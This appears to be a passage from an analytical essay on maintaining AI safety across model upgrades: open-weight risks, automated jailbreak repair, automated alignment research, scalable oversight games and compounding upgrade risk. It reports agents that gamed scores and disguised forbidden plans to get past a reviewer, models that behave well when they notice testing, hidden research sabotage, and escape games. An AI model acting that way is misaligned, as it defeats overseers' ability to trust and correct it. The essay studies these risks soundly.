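When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can repair the model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it rolled back GPT-4o. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer can publish a repaired version, but people can keep using the old one.

Hugging Face's staff found that open weights have benefits. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) credits them with supporting important research and giving more people access to powerful tools, but warns that nobody can recall a released model and that users can get around its safeguards, including by training it further. Similarly, the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* says that developers can block new ways of evading a closed model's safeguards as they discover them, but have very little control over how people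 use an open model.

Publishing a repaired version still helps with accidental faults, because most users have no reason to prefer the faulty one. It does much less against deliberate misuse, because even if 99% of users install the repair, a person looking for an unsafe model can still use an unrepaired copy. Monitoring can't make up for this, since the developer can't see what people do with a model on their own computers.

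How long a closed model's safeguards remain useful depends partly on how quickly open models catch up. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the best open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones and predicts that the gap will last. If a measure of capability such as the time horizon doubles every four months, the best closed models score about 2.8 times as high as the best open ones. Six months after a company restricts a dangerous ability, people may be able to get a similar one from an open model without those restrictions. Some software repairs, such as the delayed Brotli correction, take longer than six months.

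The post argues that this delay limits the danger of an AI takeover. If the closed models are aligned, they can warn people about the open ones and help them prepare while the closed models are still ahead. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on aligning the closed models, and the post also says that nobody currently knows how to align AI. It presents the use of open models for hacking or bioterrorism as a greater concern than takeover.

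A released model can also become more dangerous without being changed. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, a forum post about models that could help people make biological weapons, argues that the risk would rise as researchers designed more dangerous viruses and knowledge of them became public, since users could combine that knowledge with the model. Users could also learn better ways to use the model or connect it to better tools.

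Recalling an old open model would prevent less harm once better ones are available, because attackers would have less reason to use it. But this offers little reassurance, since the newer models would be at least as hard to recall.

### Defences outside the model

Even when nobody can repair a model, people can make it harder to do harm with it. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences and update their checks as new threats appear. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* argues that much better screening would reduce the risk from biological misuse, and that a far higher level of biodefence could eventually remove it. But it also argues that current defences are inadequate, and that releasing sufficiently capable models before better ones are in place would probably cause many deaths.

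Software security offers the same advantage. Once a computer's owner installs a patch for a flaw, human attackers, open models and a laboratory's runaway agents can no longer exploit it. The defender does not need to know which model an attacker is using or get its developer's help. These defences address the strongest version of the worry about recall, because an old model becomes less useful for hacking as people fix the flaws it can find.

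AI can help defenders find those flaws first, but finding them is only part of the work. The Linux news site LWN reports that a team led by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini had more than 500 potentially exploitable crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A person has to check that each one is a real problem, because AI models still sometimes report problems that don't exist. The kernel's security team then has to assess the problem, write a fix and guide it through the project's review process.

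For comparison, Ozment and Schechter counted 140 flaws in OpenBSD over seven and a half years. The two systems differ, and many of the Linux crashes may be harmless. But the volunteers and staff who maintain such software were not expecting hundreds of reports at once, and Carlini warned that they could not handle the work alone. Until they fix a flaw, an attacker with a similar model may be able to find it too.

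Screening and software repairs also work only where they are used. Someone seeking dangerous DNA could look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders, and a patch doesn't protect a computer that still runs the old version. Some harms, such as fraud and manipulation, have no supplier who could block them. Outside defences can reduce the damage from models that nobody can repair, but only if many organisations adopt them and keep them up to date.

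## Whether AI can speed up safety work as much as it speeds up capability

AI models can already find software flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. The main hope for continual safety maintenance is that AI will also make the repairs, so that whatever speeds up capability research speeds up safety research too. This is plausible because both involve much of the same daily work, such as writing code, preparing training data and running experiments.

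In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's hope that AI can speed up safety work enough to keep pace with capability. They know of no reason why AI should stop improving at the human level, and they think it could accelerate its own development so much that people would have very little time to react to new problems. They think safety work can keep pace only if AI eventually does the vast majority of the thinking involved, starting as an assistant and gradually taking over harder research.

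Their plan assumes that capability grows fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, even if it rises sharply in a short time. If AI systems doing research fitted a year of capability progress into a month, they could also fit a year of safety research into that month, provided that enough of them worked on safety and were as good at it as at capability research.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether AI models can help alignment researchers as much as they help build new models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report an early success in which AI agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Two later experiments applied AI to repairing specific faults.

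### Repairing models in automated rounds

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for recursive safety improvement, automates much of the repair cycle for *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to make a model comply with harmful requests. The method, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, works in rounds of three stages.

In the first stage, three automated red-teaming methods attack the current model, and the system keeps the attacks that succeed. In the second, it runs short trials that pair each source of attacks with each of several training methods, and shortlists up to two combinations. In the third, it runs full training with the shortlisted combinations, adjusting the data and settings when the results are poor.

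A retrained model replaces the current one only if it passes a gate with three conditions:

- *A*(new) < *A*(current)
- *B*(new) ≥ *B*(original) − *ε*
- *I*(new) ≥ *I*(original) − *ε*

Here *A* is the attack success rate, *B* the share of harmless requests the model answers in full, *I* its score for following instructions, and *ε* a small permitted loss. The last two conditions compare the new model with the original, so small losses cannot build up unnoticed over many rounds. The passing version with the largest safety gain goes into the next round, and the process stops if none passes.

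Zheng and colleagues tested the results with X-Teaming, an attack that ReSI had not used in training. In X-Teaming, several AI agents work together over a long conversation and adapt to the model's replies. The table compares ReSI with an earlier automated repair agent, which *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced in March.

| Model | Attack success before repair | After A3 | After ReSI | ReSI rounds accepted |
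|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.50% | 64.15% | 16.98% | 2 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100.00% | 95.60% | 27.67% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.74% | 57.23% | 37.74% | 3 |
| Safin-1 | 64.78% | 58.49% | 43.40% | 1 |
| Mean | 86.01% | 68.87% | 31.45% | |

These attacks succeeded 56.69% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, the best of four leading models tested for comparison. They succeeded less often against all four repaired models, which is impressive for an automated process. The improvement also carried over to an unfamiliar kind of attack, so the models had learned more than to recognise their training examples.

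However, nearly a third of the attacks still succeeded when ReSI stopped making progress. For all four models, the process ended because no candidate in the next round passed the gate. New attacks or training methods might allow further progress, but people would have to supply them, because ReSI's search procedure stayed the same throughout. The improved models did not help with the research either, since GPT-4o, an old model by then, chose among the available adjustments. A stronger research model might find better repairs, but the experiment does not show that safety research speeds up as models improve.

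The gate also protects only the abilities it measures. Ministral's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 71.21% to 66.16%, and the gate did not stop this because it tested only instruction following and willingness to answer harmless requests. The scores come from single runs, so part of the fall could be chance. X-Teaming was new to the models, but nobody had developed it specifically to defeat them. In the Go experiments, repaired programs did much worse once researchers trained new attackers against them.

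### Automated alignment researchers

Unlike ReSI, which chose from a menu of training methods, the AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) devised their own. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and jailbreaks.

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each agent read earlier research and wrote a description of its proposed method before seeing any results. It then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model or using test data. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

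For each safety test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

*c* = (*s* − *s*₀) / (1 − *s*₀),

where *s*₀ is the model's result before training, *s* its result afterwards, and 1 a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of *c* over three to five tests. This mean is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them, so a method couldn't win by doing very well on a single test.

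The best method for each failure also improved results on another test the agents never saw. The methods selected for follow-up worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations used as a final check.

For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

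Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the agents could repeatedly see how their ideas performed and revise them, while the human researchers could not. Each winning AI method was also the best of roughly 150, which inflates its score. If 150 equally good methods had scores with the same random error, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. The unseen tests guard against this when judging whether the methods work at all, but they do not make the comparison with people fair. The agents' low cost may matter more than who won. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

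The most relevant result for safety maintenance comes from a smaller experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early checkpoint of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training.

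This suggests a model can do useful safety work on its successor. But the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less than two months of progress at 14 points a year. The checkpoint had also received some alignment training already, and the score covers only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers would need to know before relying on such repairs.

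### Unequal speed-ups

Even if AI helps with both kinds of research, it may help capability research more. *Amdahl's law*, a formula from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If people must do a share *h* of the work at their usual speed, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast as people could, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

*S* = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

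If people must do a fraction *h* of the work, the overall speed-up *S* cannot exceed 1/*h*, however fast the AI becomes. For example, if people must do 20% of safety work but only 5% of capability work, AI can make safety work at most 5 times faster and capability work at most 20 times faster.

| Speed of AI on its part of the work | Safety research | Capability research | Capability speed-up divided by safety speed-up |
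|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.9 times | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 6.9 times | 1.9 |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 16.8 times | 3.5 |
| No limit | 5 times | 20 times | 4 |

The shares in the table are invented, but they show why early evidence could mislead. When AI works only twice as fast as people, the two kinds of research speed up by nearly the same amount. The gap widens as AI gets faster, because the human part of safety work comes to take up most of the remaining time. A developer that saw equal gains today could not safely assume they would stay equal.

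People may have to do a larger share of safety work than of capability work, because somebody has to decide what behaviour is acceptable and whether the evidence is good enough to release a model. But capability research has bottlenecks too, since a large training run takes a long time however quickly AI researchers plan it. A developer could also hire more people for the human part of safety work. In the example, if four times as many people finished that part in a quarter of the time, the cap on safety research would also rise to 20. In practice, judgements about safety don't divide that neatly among people, and Wen and colleagues say that alignment already has far more promising research directions than researchers.

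Another reason to expect unequal progress is that developers can most easily train AI on work that a computer can score. Capability research has many such scores, such as a training program's speed and mathematics test results. Some safety research does too, and Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly for this reason. An earlier version of their study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title replaces "reliably" with the narrower "well-characterized", which describes the evidence better.

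New or very rare failures often have no test, so the agents have nothing to aim for. Other failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and an agent that can try hundreds of ideas in 30-minute runs could try far fewer if each run took days. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, even if it keeps improving.

Supporters of automated safety research can reply that capability research also depends on judgements that are hard to score, such as which long project to pursue. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to make AI good at such judgements, and safety research would benefit from the same skill. This is a reasonable reply, but bad ideas are harder to notice in safety research, because they can produce a model that appears well behaved, while a bad capability idea usually produces one that performs poorly.

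### How much of the work goes to safety

Faster AI researchers will not help safety much if developers assign nearly all of them to capability. Suppose that each step in capability takes *C* units of research labour and making that step safe takes *A* units. If a developer gives a share *σ* of its labour to safety, safety keeps up only if

*σ* / (1 − *σ*) ≥ *A* / *C*.

If safety work gets 5% of the labour, it can keep pace only if it needs no more than one-nineteenth as much labour as capability work. If 5% were just enough and capability research then gained a fourfold speed advantage over safety research, as at the limit of the Amdahl example, the developer would have to raise safety's share to about 17%. This assumes that doubling the labour doubles the progress, which is probably optimistic.

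Nobody has a good estimate of *A*/*C*, so nobody knows what share would be enough. Safety work can also grow without its share rising. OpenAI's safety work grew a great deal in 2026, but its share rose only if the company's other research grew more slowly.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants developers always to devote a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of their computing power to safety, including research, monitoring and other safeguards. In August, OpenAI's monitoring used roughly 20% of the computing power behind the models it covered, so even a fraction that sounds generous might leave little for finding better methods.

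Commercial pressure will provide some of the money for safety work, because customers will not trust an unsafe agent with important work. Barak accepts this but thinks that markets and institutions adapt too slowly. Commercial aviation had strong reasons to become safer, yet deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100. They halved about every seven and a half years, which is far too slow for AI if the harm per failure doubles every year.

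### Trusting the research

More AI labour also gives developers more research to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways automated alignment research could fail. An AI with hidden goals could sabotage the research. People and AI could fail to find a way to align the next model, though they would know they had failed. Or the research could look convincing but contain critical errors that nobody noticed, so the developer would build the next model with false confidence.

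The last of these can happen without bad intent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that important parts of alignment research have no clear standard of success and are hard to supervise, so people and AI systems can make the same mistakes and fail to notice them. Adding AI reviewers may not help much if they share the researchers' blind spots.

The study by Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by using fixed tests and keeping some of them hidden, but it still depended heavily on one model, Opus 4.8, which proposed the methods, checked the code before each run and reviewed suspected cheating afterwards. Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, an agent built training data that imitated a test, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer.

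None of the methods the study reported came from a confirmed case of cheating, which is reassuring. But the count includes only the cheating that Opus 4.8 recognised. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, but a model that wanted to sabotage the work would try harder.

### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

If people cannot check all the research themselves, they will need AI systems they already trust to check the work of newer ones. *Scalable oversight* is the attempt to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisor. In one version, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next.

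Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well such chains would work. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. They then gave each model Elo ratings, the system used in chess, for its skill in each role. If the overseer's rating is *E*ᴳ and the opponent's is *E*ᴴ, the overseer's chance of winning is

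*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ᴴ − *E*ᴳ)/400)).

They compared these ratings with the models' Elo scores on Chatbot Arena, a measure of general ability based on people's votes for the better of two answers. This gave a line for each role showing how skill at the game grows with general ability. They used these lines to estimate the chance of successful oversight when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer. With a gap that size, people on Chatbot Arena prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

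| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

These estimates assume the best number of links in the chain. Debate's success rate of 51.7% is much higher than the others, but only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Engels and colleagues also find that the rates fall further as the model at the end of the chain gets stronger.

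A chain works only if every link holds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each link. If ten links each hold 95% of the time, all ten hold only about 60% of the time. Shorter steps make each link more reliable but require more links.

The changes in ratings are somewhat encouraging. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability improved the overseer's play more than the opponent's. In Backdoor Code it helped the attacker more, but mainly because more of the stronger attackers' harmful changes worked, and the changes were no better hidden. Oversight may therefore hold up better if developers can make it resemble the games that favour the overseer.

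The percentages are a poor guide to real systems because the games were simple, the opponents deceived because they were instructed to, and a simulated escape is very different from a real one. Developers can also give a real overseer advantages that the games lacked, such as access to the other model's internal activity or much more computing power. They can also keep the capability gap between the two models small, as in the experiment with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to assume that a trusted model can supervise a much more capable one.

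### The argument over handing safety work to AI

People who hope to automate safety research disagree about how far to go. The most ambitious plan is to build an AI that is expert in AI research, have it solve alignment, and only then release powerful AI. Barak thinks AI should help with safety research, but he thinks this plan will fail for two reasons.

He expects no pause between the arrival of an expert AI researcher and the wide use of powerful agents, because AI improves unevenly and many companies in many countries are developing and using it at once. By the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, he argues, AI will already be part of work where failures could do great harm. Events since he wrote fit this view. Companies were already using AI agents widely when Anthropic reported that Claude was leading about a quarter of its AI research.

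Barak also doubts that one brilliant idea will solve alignment. He compares it to computer security, which relies on many layers of defence that take years to put in place. In 1996, researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a once-standard method of checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used MD5 in 2020. An AI scientist could have found the weaknesses sooner, but that wouldn't have made anyone replace MD5.

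These objections have less force against a gradual handover. The plan by Shah and colleagues does not rely on a pause, because AI helps with safety research at every stage and takes on more as it improves. Automated research can also be useful without producing a brilliant idea, since a defence in many layers requires patient work refining known techniques. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues mostly did this kind of work. On power seeking, for example, 95% of their methods used preference optimisation, an established way of training a model to favour better answers over worse ones.

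Supporters of a full handover add that the first AI to take over safety research would only have to align a slightly better successor, which could then do the same, rather than solve alignment for every future system. It would also have more time in effect, since AI researchers working at 20 times human speed could do ten years of work in six months. If their successors were faster still, safety research might stay ahead of even rapid capability growth.

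This could work, but the extra time helps only if the first AI is trustworthy and can tell when its own research is wrong. Capability research would speed up as well, so the outcome depends on how much safety work gets done before the next capability step. Barak adds that an automated researcher would browse the web and use outside software, giving attackers ways to interfere with it. Shah and colleagues expect the transition to be riskier because people must make important decisions quickly, and they want better ways for people to verify the work of automated researchers.

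Delegating safety work to AI is easiest to justify when a hidden test can show whether a repair worked. Developers could hand over much of that work now, and at $4 an hour they have little reason not to. The experiments so far don't justify letting AI work unchecked on research that no test can settle. Even in the division of labour that Chen and colleagues propose, people choose or build the tests, so they still have to know which failures to look for.

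## Whether safety can be carried from each model to the next

AI can help developers repair a model with little effort, but developers soon replace that model with a stronger one. For maintenance to last until superintelligence, safety would have to survive every upgrade. Sun and colleagues, the Shanghai researchers who based their approach on the immune system, argue most explicitly that it can.

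### The induction argument

Let *A*(*t*) be an AI system at step *t* of its development, and let *M* be its *safety margin*, a precisely defined set of conditions under which it counts as safe. These could be mathematical specifications or limits on behaviour that somebody can check. Writing *A*(*t*) ∈ *M* means that the system meets all the conditions at step *t*. The argument has two hypotheses:

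- At some step *t*₀, there is a system inside the margin: *A*(*t*₀) ∈ *M*.
- For any system inside the margin, there is an upgrade process *C* whose result is also inside it: if *A*(*t*) ∈ *M*, then *A*(*t* + 1) = *C*(*A*(*t*)) ∈ *M*.

If both are true, every later version is safe too:

*A*(*t*) ∈ *M* for all *t* ≥ *t*₀.

This is a proof by induction. The first hypothesis is that the first model is safe, and the second is that if one model is safe, the next will be too. The argument is attractive because developers only have to keep upgrading a system that is already safe, rather than make a superintelligence safe from scratch.

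Sun and colleagues expect near-term systems to satisfy the first hypothesis through a combination of mathematical proof, human oversight and existing alignment methods. Today's leading models do not clearly satisfy it, since testers keep finding ways to make them misbehave. But a very limited system could satisfy it, so most of the difficulty is in satisfying the second hypothesis.

### How R²AI is supposed to keep upgrades safe

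The framework's name, R²AI, stands for "resistant and resilient AI". *Resistance* is the ability to withstand known threats, and *resilience* is the ability to recover from unforeseen ones and adapt. A filter that blocks a familiar jailbreak provides resistance, while a system is resilient if it detects an unfamiliar attack, limits the damage and learns from it.

The framework has four parts. A *fast safe model* screens all of the system's inputs and outputs, using fixed rules and small detectors that developers can retrain quickly. It passes difficult cases to a *slow safe model*, a large model that writes the answers and reasons about their long-term consequences. A *safety wind tunnel* tests both models in simulation, with an attacker that tries to make them fail and a verifier that judges whether they did. The fourth part is the outside world, where real users and attackers produce situations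 the simulations did not include.

Suppose someone finds a new way to hide instructions in a document, and a user reports it. The developer logs the case and trains the attacker to produce many variations of it. The fast model soon gets a new detector, while the slow model learns more gradually from the whole collection of attacks, so it can also handle related tricks. The verifier keeps checking that old weaknesses haven't returned. As the defences improve, the attacker has to find harder attacks, which keeps the training useful.

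Sun and colleagues propose *reset-and-recover* for failures that are too serious or too strange for this loop to handle. The developer halts the system, redefines the safety margin to cover the new threat, and rebuilds a safe version using trusted parts of earlier ones. The rebuilt system satisfies the first hypothesis again, and upgrades can resume from there.

Sun and colleagues report no experiments in their position paper. Many parts of their proposal already exist separately. ReSI's automated repair of jailbreaks is a first partial test of the attack-and-repair loop, and it helped a lot before it stalled.

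Letting the system form its own goals could make the second hypothesis harder to satisfy. Sun and colleagues want it to do so under continual supervision because they think stable internal goals would help safe behaviour carry over to new settings, but they accept that such goals could drift or become misaligned. Other researchers would rather build AI tools with no goals of their own, which would avoid this danger but make the AI somewhat less useful.

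### What the second hypothesis leaves open

The induction is valid, but almost all the disagreement is about the second hypothesis. As written, that hypothesis is also too easy to satisfy, because an upgrade process that changed nothing would keep a safe system safe forever. The argument needs a stronger version, in which each upgrade makes the system more capable and still keeps it inside the margin. That version assumes such upgrades exist all the way to superintelligence, which is the original question, so the proof cannot settle it.

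Even if a safe upgrade always exists, developers have to find it and recognise it as safe. A model that behaves well because it has noticed it is being tested could appear to be inside the margin when it is outside.

The margin itself is another problem. *M* stays the same at every step, but what counts as safe changes as AI becomes more capable. Rules that make a chatbot safe are not enough for an agent with access to a company's network. A more realistic hypothesis would let the margin change as well:

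if *A*(*t*) ∈ *M*(*t*), then *A*(*t* + 1) ∈ *M*(*t* + 1).

This is harder to satisfy, because someone has to work out the new conditions before the upgraded system can break them. For example, OpenAI's tests of its sycophantic GPT-4o update did not cover sycophancy. An unchanged system can also leave the margin if people connect it to new tools or give it more important work.

The AI-45° Law, the Shanghai laboratory's rule that safety and capability should rise together, does not supply the missing conditions. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes it as a guiding principle rather than a scientific law. The paper adds two kinds of threshold for systems whose safety has fallen behind. *Yellow lines* are early warnings that call for stricter testing. *Red lines* mark the risk of irreversible catastrophe, and the paper lists autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking,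 help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception.

These red lines are a useful list of what to watch for, but Yang and colleagues do not say what counts as crossing each one. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack in July 2026 that did little damage, and we cannot tell from the list alone whether they crossed a red line. The law also tolerates brief lapses in safety, even though a single unsafe version would break the induction.

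Sun and colleagues partly acknowledge these problems by including reset-and-recover. They say that AI systems will inevitably meet risks beyond their current safeguards. If the second hypothesis were always true, no version would leave the margin and nobody would need a reset. With resets, the argument supports a claim of safety only between serious surprises, and only if people survive each one and can stop the system.

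OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o worked because the previous version was available and the harm was limited. OpenAI's first repair in July was less successful, because its agents got around it within two days. The rebuilt system was safe only against the known problem, which was not enough.

Sun and colleagues hope that old versions of a model can act as extra layers of defence, because several imperfect layers rarely all have the same weakness. But successive models from one company are trained similarly, so they may well share weaknesses.

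### How small risks add up

Tests can make it likely that an upgrade is safe but rarely certain. Let *p*ₖ be the chance that upgrade *k* fails, given that all the earlier ones succeeded. Here a failure means an unsafe version that nobody repairs in time. The chance that safety survives *n* upgrades is

*S*(*n*) = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

| Chance that an upgrade fails | After 10 upgrades | After 50 | After 1,000 | With no end |
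|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.00004 | 0 |
| 5% every time | 0.60 | 0.08 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 5%, then 5%/2, 5%/3, 5%/4 and so on | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 5%, then half as much each time | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If capability doubles every four months and each doubling brings one upgrade, 50 upgrades take less than 17 years. They could take much less time if AI speeds up AI research.

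Safety can last forever only if the failure probabilities add up to a finite total. In the last row they add up to 10%, and the chance of lasting safety is about 90%. In the third row, every upgrade is safer than the one before, but the total still grows without limit, so failure is certain eventually, though safety would probably survive a thousand upgrades. For people deciding what to do now, the next few dozen upgrades matter more than whether safety could last forever.

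A 99% chance of getting through even 50 upgrades without a failure requires a failure probability of about 1 in 5,000 per upgrade. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US requirement that the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. Three AI upgrades a year at 1 in 5,000 each would carry a combined risk of six times that limit.

A good record would not show that developers had met this standard. By the rule of three, 50 upgrades without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 6%. At 6%, the chance of another 50 upgrades without a failure would be less than 5%. Developers therefore need some reason beyond past success to believe that the next upgrade is safe.

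Smaller upgrades help only if the risk of each upgrade falls faster than its size. Suppose developers split one upgrade into two. If each carries half the original risk, the total risk hardly changes. If each carries a quarter, the total falls by about half. Smaller upgrades may well have this advantage, because developers can compare two similar models more easily than two very different ones, but nobody has measured it.

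It may also be wrong to multiply probabilities in this way, because the 5% might reflect doubt about the whole method rather than a fresh risk at each step. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a method never fails and a 50% chance that it fails 10% of the time. The first upgrade has a 5% chance of failing, as in the table's second row, but the chance of surviving 50 upgrades is about 0.50 instead of 0.08, because each success makes it more likely that the method never fails. People who predict near-certain disaster from a small risk at each step need to show that the risk recurs.

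Repairs also improve the odds. If 5% of upgrades go wrong but developers catch and repair nine out of ten of these failures in time, the remaining risk is 0.5% per upgrade, and there is a 78% chance that safety lasts through 50 upgrades. This is the strongest argument for resilience, but it applies only to failures that leave time for a repair.

### Proving that an upgrade is safe

A developer could always keep the risk down by rejecting every upgrade, but capability would stop growing. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) examines whether a system can keep improving while its total risk stays bounded. At each step *n*, the system proposes a change to itself, and a gate accepts or rejects it. Let *d*ₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change and *u*ₙ the chance that it accepts a safe one. Lasting safety requires the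 sum of *d*ₙ over all steps to be finite, while continued improvement requires the sum of *u*ₙ to grow without limit.

Scrivens shows that the two requirements conflict for a gate that classifies changes by their observable features, if safe and unsafe changes can look alike. In that case

*u*ₙ ≤ *K* × *d*ₙ^*β*,

where *K* is a constant and *β* lies between 0 and 1. A gate that becomes stricter about unsafe changes must therefore also reject more safe ones. On the usual assumptions about how quickly *d*ₙ falls, the system eventually stops improving. In a worked example with a million proposed changes and a total risk allowance of 1, the gate could accept only about 87 safe changes.

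A gate that accepts only changes proven safe avoids this limit. If *m* is the distance between the system's current behaviour and the nearest unsafe behaviour, and *L* is the most its behaviour can shift per unit of change in its parameters, then any change smaller than *m*/*L* is safe. Scrivens tested this on GPT-2, adjusting only about 147,000 parameters. The gate accepted 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, but the guarantee depended on an estimate of *L*. Without that estimate, the guarantee covered at most 17,408 parameters.

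This is a real example of a safe step, though a very small one. A training run that produces a much more capable model changes far more than the method can cover, and the method works only if somebody can say which behaviour is unsafe. The limit on ordinary gates assumes that safe and unsafe changes do not become ever easier to tell apart, but with better AI they might. Red-teaming is the closest current practice to such a gate, so its future usefulness depends partly on whether testers improve faster than faults become harder to spot.

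*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) answers a more general claim that safety is impossible. It proves that no program can decide, for every possible AI, whether it will always behave acceptably. But developers choose which AIs to build, so they do not have to judge every possible one. If they start from parts with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, every system they build will have that property.

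Each layer of an ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, so any finite stack of layers does too. Good behaviour is harder to preserve, because harmless parts can combine to do harm. An agent allowed to read private files and another allowed to send messages could together leak secrets. Melo and colleagues suggest a judge program that replaces every unacceptable output with a safe one. The system is then as safe as the judge's rules, and they say writing those rules is the main practical difficulty.

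*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a small test of safe upgrades with a growing margin. The system tested is a self-improving runtime, the software that runs AI agents. At each release, a program searches every case in a simplified model of the runtime for a way around its safety controls. These core controls held through six further releases. One release added new abilities without needing new rules, while others needed rules for things like memory and self-improvement. The researchers also built deliberately broken versions to confirm that their checks could fail.

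This is good evidence that some protections can survive repeated upgrades. But the core checks cover the controls around an AI model, which are much easier to specify than the model's judgement. People also still had to recognise which new rules each ability required.

### The comparison with perpetual motion

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The forum post *Designing for perpetual control* quotes him as saying that developers would need a device that would "always guarantee that the new iteration is just as safe". That requirement is close to the second hypothesis of Sun and colleagues, which Yampolskiy thinks is false.

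Roman Yampolskiy does not expect maintenance to fail immediately. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he says of the defenders, "We can definitely keep up for a while." He argues that the gap in intelligence eventually becomes too large, and that defenders must protect everything while an attacker needs only one weakness. In September 2026 he told The Great Simplification that a superintelligence would be safe only if it never made a mistake, however much it improved itself and whoever tried to corrupt it.

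Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break arguments from podcast interviews into their premises. Several of Yampolskiy's premises do not depend on the comparison with physics:

- AI systems will keep learning and will eventually modify themselves.
- Permanent safety means software with no bugs for a hundred years or more, which nobody has ever produced.
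- Mathematical proof can approach certainty but never reach it, especially for a system that rewrites itself.
- Such a system could store parts of its code elsewhere, beyond the reach of any guarantee.
- An existential failure allows no second chance.

The comparison proves little, because perpetual motion would break conservation of energy, while no known law rules out an endless series of safe upgrades. *Designing for perpetual control* also argues that only a tiny fraction of the ways a learning machine could change are safe, so it will eventually change in an unsafe way. That would follow if the changes were random, but developers choose them and can correct mistakes. The post replies that such corrections cannot work against complex evolutionary dynamics, but that is what it needed to prove.

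Requiring software to have no bugs is also too strict. Aircraft software contains faults, but people fly safely because very few of those faults can cause a crash. A superintelligence would need to avoid catastrophic failures that nobody could repair, which is difficult but does not require perfection. The lack of a guarantee also does not make disaster certain. In the table's last row, every upgrade carries some risk, yet safety has a 90% chance of lasting forever.

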